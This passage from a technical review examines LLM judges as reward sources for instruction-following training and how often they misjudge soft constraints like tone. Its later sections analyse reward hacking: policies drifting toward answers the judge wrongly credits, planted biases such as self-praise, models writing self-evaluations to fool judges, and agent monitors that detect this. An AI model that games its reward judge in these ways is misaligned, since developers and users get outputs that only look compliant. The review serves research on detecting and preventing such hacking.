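| Judge with checklist, and code (RLCF) | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 37.1 |
| Judge without checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 41.5 |

The model improved on all four tests when the judge had the checklist, though by a negligible 0.1 points on strict IFEval, and got worse on all four when it didn't. The FollowBench figure for the judge without a checklist may be unreliable, because the paper lists the same scores for it and another baseline at three of the five difficulty levels, but the other results also favor the checklist. Some of the difference could come from the code checks, which only RLCF had. But InFoBench tests open-ended prompts with several requirements,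 and if most of those requirements are also open-ended, code can't account for much of the eight-point gap there.

The reward model scored higher than RLCF on AlpacaEval, where a judge picks the better answer overall, but lower on the three tests of following constraints. A developer who mainly wants answers that people find pleasant might reasonably choose the reward model.

The way a model wrote the checklist affected results about as much as the presence of a judge did. The trained model scored 72.8 on FollowBench with checklists written directly from the prompt and 75.3 with checklists based on flawed answers. On strict IFEval the scores were 69.5 and 72.6, and on InFoBench there was no real difference. These training results give some support to the idea that flawed answers are a good source of criteria.

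### RECAST's gains by kind of constraint

Guo, Liu and colleagues report separate scores for soft and hard constraints within the same prompts, which none of VERIF's benchmark results provide. They built their benchmark, RECAST-Test, from RECAST prompts with at least 15 constraints. It has four levels, which use the same tasks with 5, 10, 15 or all of their constraints. At each level, GPT-4o judges the soft constraints and programs check the hard ones.

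After RLVC, the average score rose modestly, from 30.54 to 31.96 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 31.25 to 32.33 for Qwen2.5 7B. The average combines three measures at each level: the share of answers that meet all the soft constraints, all the hard constraints, and both. The next table shows the first two measures before and after RLVC.

| Constraints in the prompt | Llama: soft | Llama: hard | Qwen: soft | Qwen: hard |
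|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.0 → 83.5 | 21.0 → 21.0 | 87.5 → 85.5 | 18.5 → 22.5 |
| 10 | 78.5 → 79.5 | 15.0 → 17.5 | 76.5 → 78.0 | 17.0 → 19.0 |
| 15 | 63.5 → 64.0 | 6.0 → 11.5 | 66.5 → 65.5 | 11.5 → 10.5 |
| All | 52.0 → 53.0 | 8.0 → 10.0 | 54.0 → 55.5 | 5.0 → 11.0 |
| Mean of the four levels | 70.0 → 70.0 | 12.5 → 15.0 | 71.1 → 71.1 | 13.0 → 15.8 |

Averaged over the levels, RLVC didn't improve either model on soft constraints. The whole gain came from hard constraints and from answers that met both hard and soft constraints, whose share rose from 9.1% to 10.9% for Llama and from 9.6% to 10.1% for Qwen.

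After RLVC training, both models were slightly worse at soft constraints in the shortest prompts and mostly a little better in the longer ones. This contradicts Guo, Liu and colleagues' claim that RLVC improves performance at every level and steadily raises the satisfaction of soft constraints. All these scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 prompts per level, so a change of one point would be two answers. The exact tie in both means is a coincidence, and a true gain of a point or two could easily be hidden, but a gain as large as the ten points that VERIF's judge added on CFBench could not.

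The training log fits this picture.

| Training step | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from the judge | 0.411 | 0.428 | 0.445 | 0.431 | 0.415 |
| Reward from code checks | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.030 | 0.018 |
| All hard constraints met (%) | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 10.9 |

The judge's reward rose for 100 steps and then fell nearly to where it had started. If the policy was shifting from easy soft constraints to hard ones, as Guo, Liu and colleagues believe, it seems to have lost what it had learned. Almost all the improvement on hard constraints came in the last 50 steps, while the reward from code checks was falling, a combination that is difficult to explain except as noise.

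The scale of the logged values is also puzzling. If the code's reward were the average share of hard constraints met, it couldn't be 0.011 when 4.8% of answers met all of them, because those answers alone would bring the average to at least 0.048. The direction of the curves is probably more informative than their values.

RLVC gained 4.7 points on FollowBench with Llama and 3.6 with Qwen. Some of this improvement may well be on soft constraints, but the published scores aren't split by constraint type, so the amount is unknown. The gains on IFEval's loose score were smaller, at 1.1 and 0.6 points. RLVC also has no run without the judge, so even a clear gain on soft constraints would not show that the judge caused it.

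### Rubrics on a larger model

RIFL tests whether judge rewards still help a model that already follows instructions well. He et al. used a language model to write rubrics for human-written prompts, and they trained a judge on verdicts from human experts. The policy earned a reward only if this judge accepted every rubric item.

The AdvancedIF benchmark has 1,645 prompts with expert-written rubrics that average between six and ten items. OpenAI's o3-mini checks each answer against its rubric, and an answer passes only if it meets every item.

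| Part of AdvancedIF | Before RIFL | After RIFL |
|---|---|---|
| Many constraints in one prompt | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| Instructions from earlier in a conversation | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 42.4 | 51.5 |

The largest gain is in following the system prompt, which is promising for soft constraints because a company would normally set its assistant's tone and voice there. But an expert-written rubric can still consist mostly of hard constraints. In the paper's example, about hikes in the Ozarks, the items cover the number and order of the hikes, the number of paragraphs, and the format of the headings and times. RIFL leaves all such items to the judge, and the results don't separate them from items about meaning.

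Outside AdvancedIF, the gains were small. On MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, the score rose from 37.4 to 40.3, a difference of about eight of its 273 prompts. On IFEval, where there was little room to improve, the score rose from 89.9 to 90.0.

He and colleagues also compared three rewards. The all-or-nothing reward did best, with an average of 58.1, while the mean over the rubric items reached 53.6. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues, who found the mean slightly better. He and colleagues suggest two explanations, but neither is convincing. The first is that the stricter reward suits a test that counts only complete answers, but Zhang and colleagues' tests also counted only complete answers. The second is that mistaken verdicts on single items make the mean noisy, but the all-or-nothing reward depends on the same verdicts, and a single mistaken "no" reduces it to zero.

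A reward that combined the two equally has a listed score of 55.7, but its three component scores average 52.8, so one of the printed numbers must be wrong. The conflict between the two studies remains unexplained, so a developer would have to try both rewards.

### Does training on one kind of constraint help with the other?

Guo, Liu and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on only the soft or only the hard constraints in RECAST. Each version did better on the kind it had not trained on than a model trained on the original Tülu 3 prompts and answers. A gain on IFEval, which tests hard constraints, can therefore still come from a judge that scores soft ones. Improvement in the other direction suggests that code checks might be enough, but training on both kinds gave the best results overall, and the version trained on hard constraints fell behind on soft ones, especially in longer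 prompts.

This is encouraging, but the models in the experiment appear to have been trained with supervised fine-tuning rather than RLVC. A fine-tuned model imitates whole answers, and in RECAST strong models wrote those answers. An answer that meets a word limit may also be polite and well organised, so the model can learn those qualities too, whereas a code check for the word limit does not reward them.

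In VERIF's reinforcement-learning ablations, training on soft constraints helped with hard constraints more than the reverse. Rewards for soft constraints alone raised the strict IFEval score by 7.8 points, compared with 6.3 points for hard constraints alone. Some of VERIF's "soft" constraints concern formatting, which IFEval also covers, so the true carry-over is probably smaller. Rewards for hard constraints alone did not change the published CFBench score.

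A possible reason comes from Yoon and colleagues' results with CALIF, in which training on hard constraints helped with constraints on meaning only when another part of the reward kept the answers sensible. A judge of soft constraints may partly serve the same purpose by rejecting answers that make no sense.

### Tests that depend on judges

The tests that contain soft constraints (FollowBench, CFBench, InFoBench, RECAST-Test and AdvancedIF) all use language models for at least part of the scoring. A policy trained to satisfy one judge is therefore tested by another.

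Using different judges for training and testing helps prevent a policy from raising its test score by exploiting its training judge. He et al. trained with their own judge and tested with o3-mini, so a trick that worked only on the training judge would not have raised the AdvancedIF score. Using a second judge doesn't protect against preferences that both judges share. If both accept a stock apology as sincere, the test will record an improvement when the policy learns to produce one.

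This uncertainty affects even the best comparison, between VERIF with and without its judge, QwQ-32B. The ten-point difference on CFBench could mean that the answers were better, or it could partly reflect scoring biases shared by QwQ-32B and the test's judge. Human readers could resolve this by comparing answers from the two runs without knowing which run produced each answer.

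## How often judges are wrong about soft constraints

If a soft constraint says that a reply must not blame the customer, a judge that passes a reply that does so makes a false positive error, and a judge that fails a reply that doesn't makes a false negative error. To count these errors, researchers need correct verdicts to compare with the judge's. They can ask people for verdicts, treat the verdicts of stronger judges as correct, or have a model write answers that deliberately meet or break a constraint, so that they know the correct verdict in advance. Results differ so much between these tests that a figure for a judge's accuracy means little unless the reader knows which answers it judged.

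### Judges against people

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 842 instructions from existing benchmarks, real users and a language model. Some are single requests, and others include a longer conversation or a system prompt. Each instruction has a checklist of about five constraints, which people corrected by hand. Sixteen models wrote the 6,011 answers, but a single model wrote all the answers to each instruction, so a judge couldn't do well just by recognising the better model.

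The researchers used a benchmark's own programs to check its constraints where it came with them. For the rest, 22 students and graduates labelled the answers constraint by constraint. Two people labelled each answer, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on 92% of verdicts, but people who mostly answer "met" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement.

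The judge received the instruction, the answer and the whole checklist, and gave a yes or no for each item. Wen and colleagues ranked the answers by their share of "yes" verdicts, as RECAST's reward would. They tested the ranking only on pairs where one answer was at least as good on every constraint and better on at least one. Of the shop's four replies, A (the good letter with an unexplained technical word) and C (the rude one) would form such a pair. A and B would not, because each breaks a constraint that the other meets.

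The table shows some of the results. An F1 score for broken constraints is high only if the judge detects most violations and most of its rejections are correct. Kendall's correlation is 1 if the judge ranks every pair correctly and about 0 if it ranks them at random.

| Judge | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints broken | Ranking (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who hadn't worked on the labels | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
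| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.865 | 0.455 | 0.356 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.751 | 0.297 | 0.089 |

The first column makes the weaker judges look better than they are. About 75% of the labels are "met", so a judge that always answered "yes" would score roughly 0.85 there. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which supplied the verdicts for RLCF, scores slightly less than that.

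The two F1 scores also allow a rough estimate of the error rates, rough because the scores are averages over instructions and the calculation treats them as if they covered all verdicts together. By this estimate, Gemini 3 Pro accepts about 40% of broken constraints, QwQ-32B about 64% and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct about 83%, while all three reject only 5–7% of the constraints that the answer met. Human judges also accept about a third of the broken ones, so some of these "errors" are probably reasonable disagreements. But the difference between QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is large, and it fits Peng and colleagues' finding that training with QwQ-32B produced the better policy.

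Judges did best on constraints of number and format. They did worst, and fell furthest behind people, on style (including tone) and situation (personas and imagined scenarios). Wen and colleagues suspect that a yes-or-no verdict doesn't suit constraints that depend so much on social context. Judges also had difficulty with conditional instructions, such as "apologise if the fault is ours, and otherwise explain the warranty". In VERIF's pilot, by contrast, judges did worse on hard constraints than on soft ones. Newer judges may be better at counting, but the two studies also score judges differently.

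The judges ranked answers better with the checklist. When they had to pick the better answer in each pair without it, QwQ-32B's ranking score fell from 0.356 to 0.178, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's from 0.181 to 0.048. No purpose-built reward model scored above 0.133. Judges also found it harder to rank the answers of stronger models, probably because those answers were better and more alike. A judge that is adequate at the start of training may therefore become less adequate as the policy improves.

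In another experiment, twelve judges used checklists to pick the best of eight answers to each of 300 new instructions from users of a chat service. The answers Gemini 3 Flash picked met 85.1% of their constraints, and those Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked met 80.7%, the lowest score. Six of the judges were within half a percentage point of that score, so the weakest may have done little better than picking at random.

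Human labels are the most direct test of a judge, but Wen and colleagues had to leave out the cases on which people can't agree. They removed instructions with ambiguous constraints and kept a pair of answers only if two reviewers both found the preference correct and clear, as they did for 71.2% of pairs. A reply whose apology some readers find sincere and others find grudging would probably have been excluded. The policy will produce many such replies during training, and the judge will have to evaluate each one.

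### Answers written to pass or fail

Judges can also be tested with almost no human labels. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested four candidate judges for a benchmark of long conversations. They used 500 pairs, each consisting of a constraint and a task. The constraints came from real conversations with chatbots, for example "All responses must be snarky". For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each wrote one answer meant to satisfy the constraint and one meant to violate it, giving 2,000 answers. The researchers read some of these to confirm that they satisfied or violated the constraints as intended.

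| Judge | Satisfying answers rejected (%) | Violating answers accepted (%) | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, Instruct | 15.1 | 1.7 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, Thinking | 11.9 | 1.6 | 93.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.5 | 0.7 | 93.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 8.9 | 1.3 | 94.9 |

In this test, the judges hardly ever accept a violation, and nearly all of their errors are rejections of responses that comply. *IF-RewardBench* found the opposite, and the difference is too large for the choice of judges to explain. The most likely cause is that most violations in this test are deliberate. A model that deliberately violates "apologetic in tone" will write something cold or insulting, which any judge can recognise. The test contains few of the much harder cases, in which a policy tries to apologise but falls short.

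The measured rate of false negatives may be higher than the true rate. Answers written to satisfy a constraint sometimes fail to, and the test then counts a judge's correct rejection as an error. If the two models that wrote the answers failed on 4% of those meant to satisfy a constraint, nearly half of GLM-4.7's apparent false negatives could be correct rejections.

Canaverde and colleagues had also removed the constraints that are hardest to judge, such as "Write a creative response". They had three models judge answers to 100 tasks for each constraint, and kept the constraint only if all three agreed on at least 70% of them. This is a sensible rule for a benchmark, but the three models were GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and the Instruct version of Qwen3-235B-A22B, which are three of the four judges in the table. The test therefore covers constraints on which these models already tended to agree.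 The results don't distinguish between types of constraint, so they don't show whether tone was harder to judge than format, even within this easier set.

### Judges against stronger judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared cheaper judges with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The panel's majority vote on each rubric item counted as the correct verdict.

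| Judge | Agreement (%): medicine | Agreement (%): science | False positives: medicine | False positives: science | False negatives: medicine | False negatives: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0 | 90.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
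| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Each judge's three figures for a subject are percentages of all verdicts, so they add up to about 100. The error figures therefore understate how often a judge accepts an item the answer fails. If the panel rejected half of the medical items, GPT-4o-mini's 10.3% would mean it accepted about a fifth of the rejected items.

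Almost all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's errors are false positives. It must have accepted at least 37% of the medical items that the panel rejected, and probably far more. Yoon and colleagues used a model of this name as the "stronger judge" in their comparison with CALIF. That model gave ratings from 1 to 10 instead of checking a rubric, so these results may not carry over, but they are a reason not to treat the comparison as a test of the best available judges.

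Judges with similar agreement rates can make different kinds of errors, and the difference matters for training. GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-20B agree with the panel about equally often, but GPT-5-mini makes several times as many false positives as false negatives, while GPT-OSS-20B's errors are more evenly split between the two.

A panel of models can also be wrong as a group. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this against about 3,200 verdicts by experts in each subject, using different rubrics and answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The panel's members had macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for passes and failures, out of 100) between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B was within that range, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. So the 8% of verdicts on which GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with the panel may have been wrong no more often than the panel's own.

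Each member of the panel agreed with the other two on 95–97% of verdicts, which suggests that the three share many of their errors against the experts' labels. Some of the gap also arises because the experts don't always agree with one another. Gemini 3 Pro's two F1 scores in *IF-RewardBench* average 79.5 on the same scale, close to its 80.6 and 80.7 here. The figure is more believable because two teams got nearly the same result with different subjects and annotators.

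These results may not apply as well to tone, because the rubrics mostly check whether an answer contains a particular fact or piece of advice. A judge that is good at finding a drug's side effects in a paragraph may still miss an accusation in a polite sentence.

### Do the errors average out?

Guo, Liu and colleagues argue that averaging dilutes a judge's mistakes, meaning mistakes that are unrelated to one another. They add that reward models that agree with people only 60–70% of the time have been good enough to improve a policy, whereas their own judge agreed with experts 90.1% of the time. That figure covers only constraints the judge had rejected, so it doesn't measure false positives.

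Some algebra shows when the argument works. Let R be the share of constraints that an answer really meets. Suppose that the judge passes a broken constraint with probability a and fails a met one with probability b, whatever the answer and whatever the constraint. The expected reward is then

(1 − b) · R + a · (1 − R) = (1 − a − b) · R + a

With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, the expected reward falls from 0.8 to 0.78 for the good letters A and B, and rises from 0.4 to 0.44 for the rude letter C and from 0.2 to 0.27 for the rambling letter D. The order stays the same, and the gaps shrink by 15%. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which has shrunk by the same proportion, so these expected rewards give exactly the same advantages as the true rewards. This holds for any a and b that add up to less than 1.

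The actual rewards in any one group will scatter around these averages. The scatter cancels out over many groups, but it slows learning. A long list of constraints helps less than Guo, Liu and colleagues suppose, because averaging over more constraints shrinks the difference between two answers' rewards faster than it reduces the noise. Suppose the judge assesses every constraint for two answers, one that meets them all and one that breaks a single constraint. With five constraints, the expected rewards differ by 0.17, and the judge's errors give that difference a standard deviation of 0.14. With 13 constraints, about the average in RECAST, the difference is only 0.065 and its standard deviation is 0.087.

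The algebra also assumes that all constraints are equally hard to judge. If they aren't, each one counts in proportion to its own value of 1 − a − b. A perfect code check has a weight of 1. At the rates estimated from *IF-RewardBench*, a constraint judged by Gemini 3 Pro would have a weight of a little over a half, and one judged by QwQ-32B less than a third. A developer who averages code checks and QwQ-32B's verdicts equally is in effect giving the word limit about three times as much weight as the tone.

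The argument fails altogether when the errors depend on the answer. Suppose reply C blames the customer in courteous, technical language, and the judge mistakes the courtesy for an apology and the technical terms for clarity. The table shows what happens to the group under RECAST's mean as the judge wrongly credits C with more of its three soft constraints but gets every other verdict right.

| Soft constraints wrongly credited to C | C's reward | C's advantage | Advantage of A and of B |
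|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.58 | +0.96 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.82 |
| 2 | 0.8 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 1.0 | +1.00 | +0.33 |

With three false positives, the rude letter has the highest advantage in the group, and training reinforces it three times as strongly as either good letter. If a were 0.10, this would happen to one such letter in a thousand if the errors were independent, but it could happen to one in ten if a single misreading caused all three. If the judge misreads this style of letter every time, training on more groups doesn't help, because each group reinforces the same wrong behavior. The policy may then exploit the error by writing more such letters.

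There is some evidence that many of the judges' errors persist when they assess the same answer repeatedly. Wen and colleagues had two judges assess each answer several times and took each judge's majority verdict, which should remove mistakes made only by chance. With seven votes, GLM-4.6's ranking score rose from 0.422 to 0.484, while Qwen3-32B's rose only from 0.285 to 0.298. Nine votes were no better than seven. People scored 0.755, so most of the gap between the judges and people remained after voting had removed most of the random error.

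Some of the errors are systematic. When a system prompt and a user's message conflicted, the benchmark counted the answer that obeyed the system prompt as correct. In one case, the system prompt demanded exactly one sentence and the user asked for at least two, and both GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 preferred the answer that obeyed the user. Across all the instructions from the same source as these conflicts, GLM-4.6's ranking score in direct comparisons was −0.568, much worse than guessing. The conflicts in the published examples concern format, but the same error could occur when a shop's system prompt sets a tone and a customer asks for a different one.

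## How a model in training exploits the judge

Suppose that a judge makes only one kind of mistake: it accepts letters that politely blame the customer. If such letters make up 2% of the policy's replies when training starts, the judge grades 98% of the replies correctly. But a group of 16 replies has a 28% chance of containing at least one of these letters. When one appears in a group with replies that the judge rejects, GRPO gives it a positive advantage, and the policy becomes a little more likely to write another. More groups then contain such letters, so GRPO reinforces them more often. If they eventually make up 60% of the replies, the same judge grades only 40% correctly.

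The judge's accuracy falls during training, even though the judge itself hasn't changed, because the policy moves towards answers the judge misgrades. A developer therefore can't rely on an accuracy measured before training. This shift stops by itself only when the judge wrongly credits almost every reply in a group, so that their rewards tie.

Many of the judge's mistakes never start this process because the policy rarely writes anything that would trigger them. For example, a judge might accept a letter in Latin as clear to a reader without technical knowledge, but the policy will hardly ever write one. In experiments on mathematics problems, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026) found that a policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product of how often the policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it.

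### Measuring exploitation during training

Mahmoud and colleagues followed the process through four training runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with a weighted rubric that the policy didn't see. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward for one run and GPT-OSS-120B for the other, with all other settings the same. GPT-4o-mini had agreed with their panel of three frontier models much less often than GPT-OSS-120B had, so the two serve as a weak and a strong judge. The panel graded the policy's answers throughout training, but its grades did not affect the reward.

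A rising reward can mean better answers or more false credit. To separate the two, the researchers looked only at rubric items that the policy had apparently just learned to satisfy. They tested it every 25 steps on 300 prompts in each subject. For each rubric item, let N be 1 if the training judge credits it now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and let J be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With w as the item's weight,

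exploitation rate = Σ w · N · J / Σ w · N

Suppose that, over 25 steps, the judge starts to credit the shop's policy with "apologetic" (weight 80) and "free of blame" (weight 100), and the panel unanimously rejects "free of blame". The exploitation rate is 100/180, or 56%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

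By the end of both runs with the weak judge, most of the new credit in any 25 steps went to items that the whole panel rejected. In the science run, this was already true at the first measurement. A larger policy didn't help when the researchers repeated the medical run with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate is conservative in one way, because a credit counts as false only if the whole panel agrees that it is. But the rate also includes changes unrelated to learning. The policy's answers vary from one sample to the next, so a borderline item may fail at one checkpoint and pass at the next by chance. Even a policy that had stopped learning would have some new credits, some of them false. Mahmoud and colleagues take the steady 15–28% as evidence that a strong judge reduces exploitation without eliminating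 it, but that range could equally be the judge's ordinary error rate on borderline items.

The rise under the weak judge is more informative, though part of it may have occurred only because genuine improvements were running out, as the panel's scores suggest. In the medical run, the average reward based on the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising. The policy therefore did learn something from the weak judge, and the paper's claim that its gains "do not transfer" is too strong, though it is roughly right after about 200 steps.

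The medical policies were also tested on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor a panel member, graded 1,000 answers at each checkpoint.

| Training step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the weak judge | 0.214 | 0.255 | 0.293 | 0.282 | 0.280 | 0.277 |
| Trained with the strong judge | 0.214 | 0.266 | 0.303 | 0.317 | 0.313 | 0.316 |

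With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about 19% of its gain. (The paper reports 25%, which doesn't match its own scores.) There was only one run per judge, so this 0.015 decline could partly be luck. The gap between the two runs is better evidence, because it grew from almost nothing at step 50 to 0.039 at step 450.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a much steeper decline. They also used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, with Qwen3-8B as the policy and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge that only monitored progress. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. On the hardest part of HealthBench, it peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score given by GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. This confirmation is only partly independent, since both studies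 came largely from the data company Scale AI and used rubrics from the same collection. But the two policies came from different generations of Qwen models, and the stronger judge's score peaked at about the same point in training.

### What the judges wrongly accepted

Mahmoud and colleagues' four runs produced 53,447 false credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the training judge's explanation and the panel's objections, then wrote a sentence on what had gone wrong. A smaller model sorted these sentences into categories. The table gives the shares of the three main categories, with invented examples from the shop's letters.

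| Error | Share | Example with a soft constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound item | 36.0% | The item is "apologetic and free of blame". The reply apologises, then blames the customer for skipping an update. |
| Crediting content that isn't stated | 34.6% | The item is "accepts responsibility". The reply offers a refund, and the judge infers that the shop accepts responsibility. |
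| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | The item is "expresses regret". The reply observes that a broken connection is frustrating for anyone. |

The judge's prompt already included the rule that an item with several parts is met only if every part is met. The judge broke this rule in more than a third of its false credits, so a more strongly worded prompt seems unlikely to prevent these errors.

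The strong judge gave about one-seventh as many false credits as the weak one, but the types of false credit occurred in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that judges share these weaknesses rather than each having its own. Some of the similarity may come from the method, because the same two models described and sorted every case. The stable proportions also suggest that the policy was writing more and more answers that nearly met an item, rather than exploiting a single trick. A weak judge can't tell these near misses from answers that do meet the item.

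Most items in these rubrics require a fact or a piece of advice. In a sample of 500 rubrics, style and communication accounted for only 11.3% of the weight. The error with compound items should still occur with soft constraints, and VERIF's reward is especially vulnerable to it because a single verdict has to cover "apologetic, free of blame and clear", which is in effect one large compound item.

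Unstated content is harder to handle when judging tone than when judging facts. If a rubric asks for a drug's side effects, the developer can tell the judge to credit only what the answer states. That rule wouldn't work for tone, which readers mostly have to infer. For example, "The router would still be working if the firmware had been updated" implies that the customer is at fault without stating it, so a judge that ignored implications would pass it as free of blame.

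### Biases planted on purpose

In ordinary training, researchers can't observe an answer's true quality, and a judge may have many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the judge's score as a sum:

J = r + B + ε

Here, r is the true quality of the answer, B is the effect of the judge's biases, and ε is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when the average B rises while the average r stays level or falls.

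To make B visible, the researchers planted a bias. Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer as usual, while a second judge, running on the same model, checked for one chosen feature and the answer earned a bonus of 0.5 if it was present. The four features were particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and self-praise, such as a closing remark that the answer meets all the requirements. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, in eight runs with one planted bias each, using prompts from VerInstruct (VERIF's own set) and HealthBench.

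The researchers dated the start of hacking to the training step when the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had each passed a threshold. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

| Planted bias | Start of hacking on VerInstruct (step) | Start of hacking on HealthBench (step) |
|---|---|---|
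| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | None seen | 68 |
| Layout | 301 | None seen |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

They explain the differences by how often each feature occurred in good answers during the first 60 steps. On VerInstruct, the odds of finding the favoured words were 1.09 times as high in good answers as in bad ones. The ratio was 0.86 for the layout and 0.53 for self-praise. The order was the same on HealthBench. When a feature is common in good answers, ordinary training reinforces it along with them, so the policy comes across the bonus sooner. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. If the shop's judge overrated stock courtesies such as "we value your custom", hacking would probably start early, because good letters contain them too.

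Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, use of the feature increased by at least 40% within 100 steps. The layout was the exception, probably because Qwen3-4B had trouble producing it. When asked for it directly, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with 95–100% for the other features.

Hacking also made the policies worse at following instructions. On Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training on VerInstruct with no planted bias. It scored 27.3 when the planted bias concerned words or layout, and 23.7 when it concerned self-praise. IFBench uses only code checks, so another judge's preferences can't explain the decline, but the scores also don't show what happened to tone.

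A bonus of 0.5 is a large bias, but the policy found the biases in the same order when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0. At least one of these features has also turned up without anyone planting it. Mahmoud and colleagues recount that He and colleagues, in their work on AdvancedIF, found that models fooled the judge by writing long evaluations of their own answers. He and colleagues then added rubric items that penalised such tricks, which works once somebody has noticed the trick.

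Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language model agent could tell from training records when hacking began. The agent had the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores for each step, but couldn't see how much of a score was bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed which feature the policy was exploiting, and narrowed down when that feature became common. The best version detected the hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of the start were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the layout run, where hacking developed gradually. General-purpose coding agents also detected all six but dated them less accurately. Two simpler monitors, which looked at a few answers from one step at a time, missed three.

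Comparing steps helps because a letter that ends by praising itself may look merely odd until the same ending appears in hundreds of others. But all six runs contained hacking, so they don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. A planted phrase is also much easier to spot than a gradual drift from sincere apologies to hollow ones.

### Stronger judges and narrower items

Using a stronger training judge is the most direct way to reduce false credit, and it had the largest effect in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. However, a judge that is strong in medicine may be weak on tone, since style was among the areas where the judges in Wen and colleagues' tests did worst. A stronger judge also can't correct a rubric that leaves out something important. Even when the policy was trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, frontier models that graded without the rubric usually preferred the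 original policy's answers.

Cost is the other obstacle. The stronger judge that Yang and colleagues used cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so they ran it only every 20 steps, on a fixed set of test prompts. A developer could do the same and stop training when the two judges' scores start to diverge, but would not notice any weakness that both judges share.

Splitting compound items takes fewer resources and targets the most common error. Under the standard in *From Structure to Validity* (2026), each final item should contain "exactly one independently fail-able requirement". "Apologetic and free of blame" contains two. The method has a model divide such an item into parts that are all necessary. But if the reward is a simple mean of the parts, a letter that apologises and then blames the customer would get half the credit for the pair, where the original item called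 for none.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that repeatedly splitting rubric items made judges more accurate, and that policies trained on the resulting rubrics matched human preferences better. Its method also removes redundant items and adjusts the weights of items that tend to pass or fail together. Without that adjustment, splitting one constraint into four would quadruple its influence on the reward.

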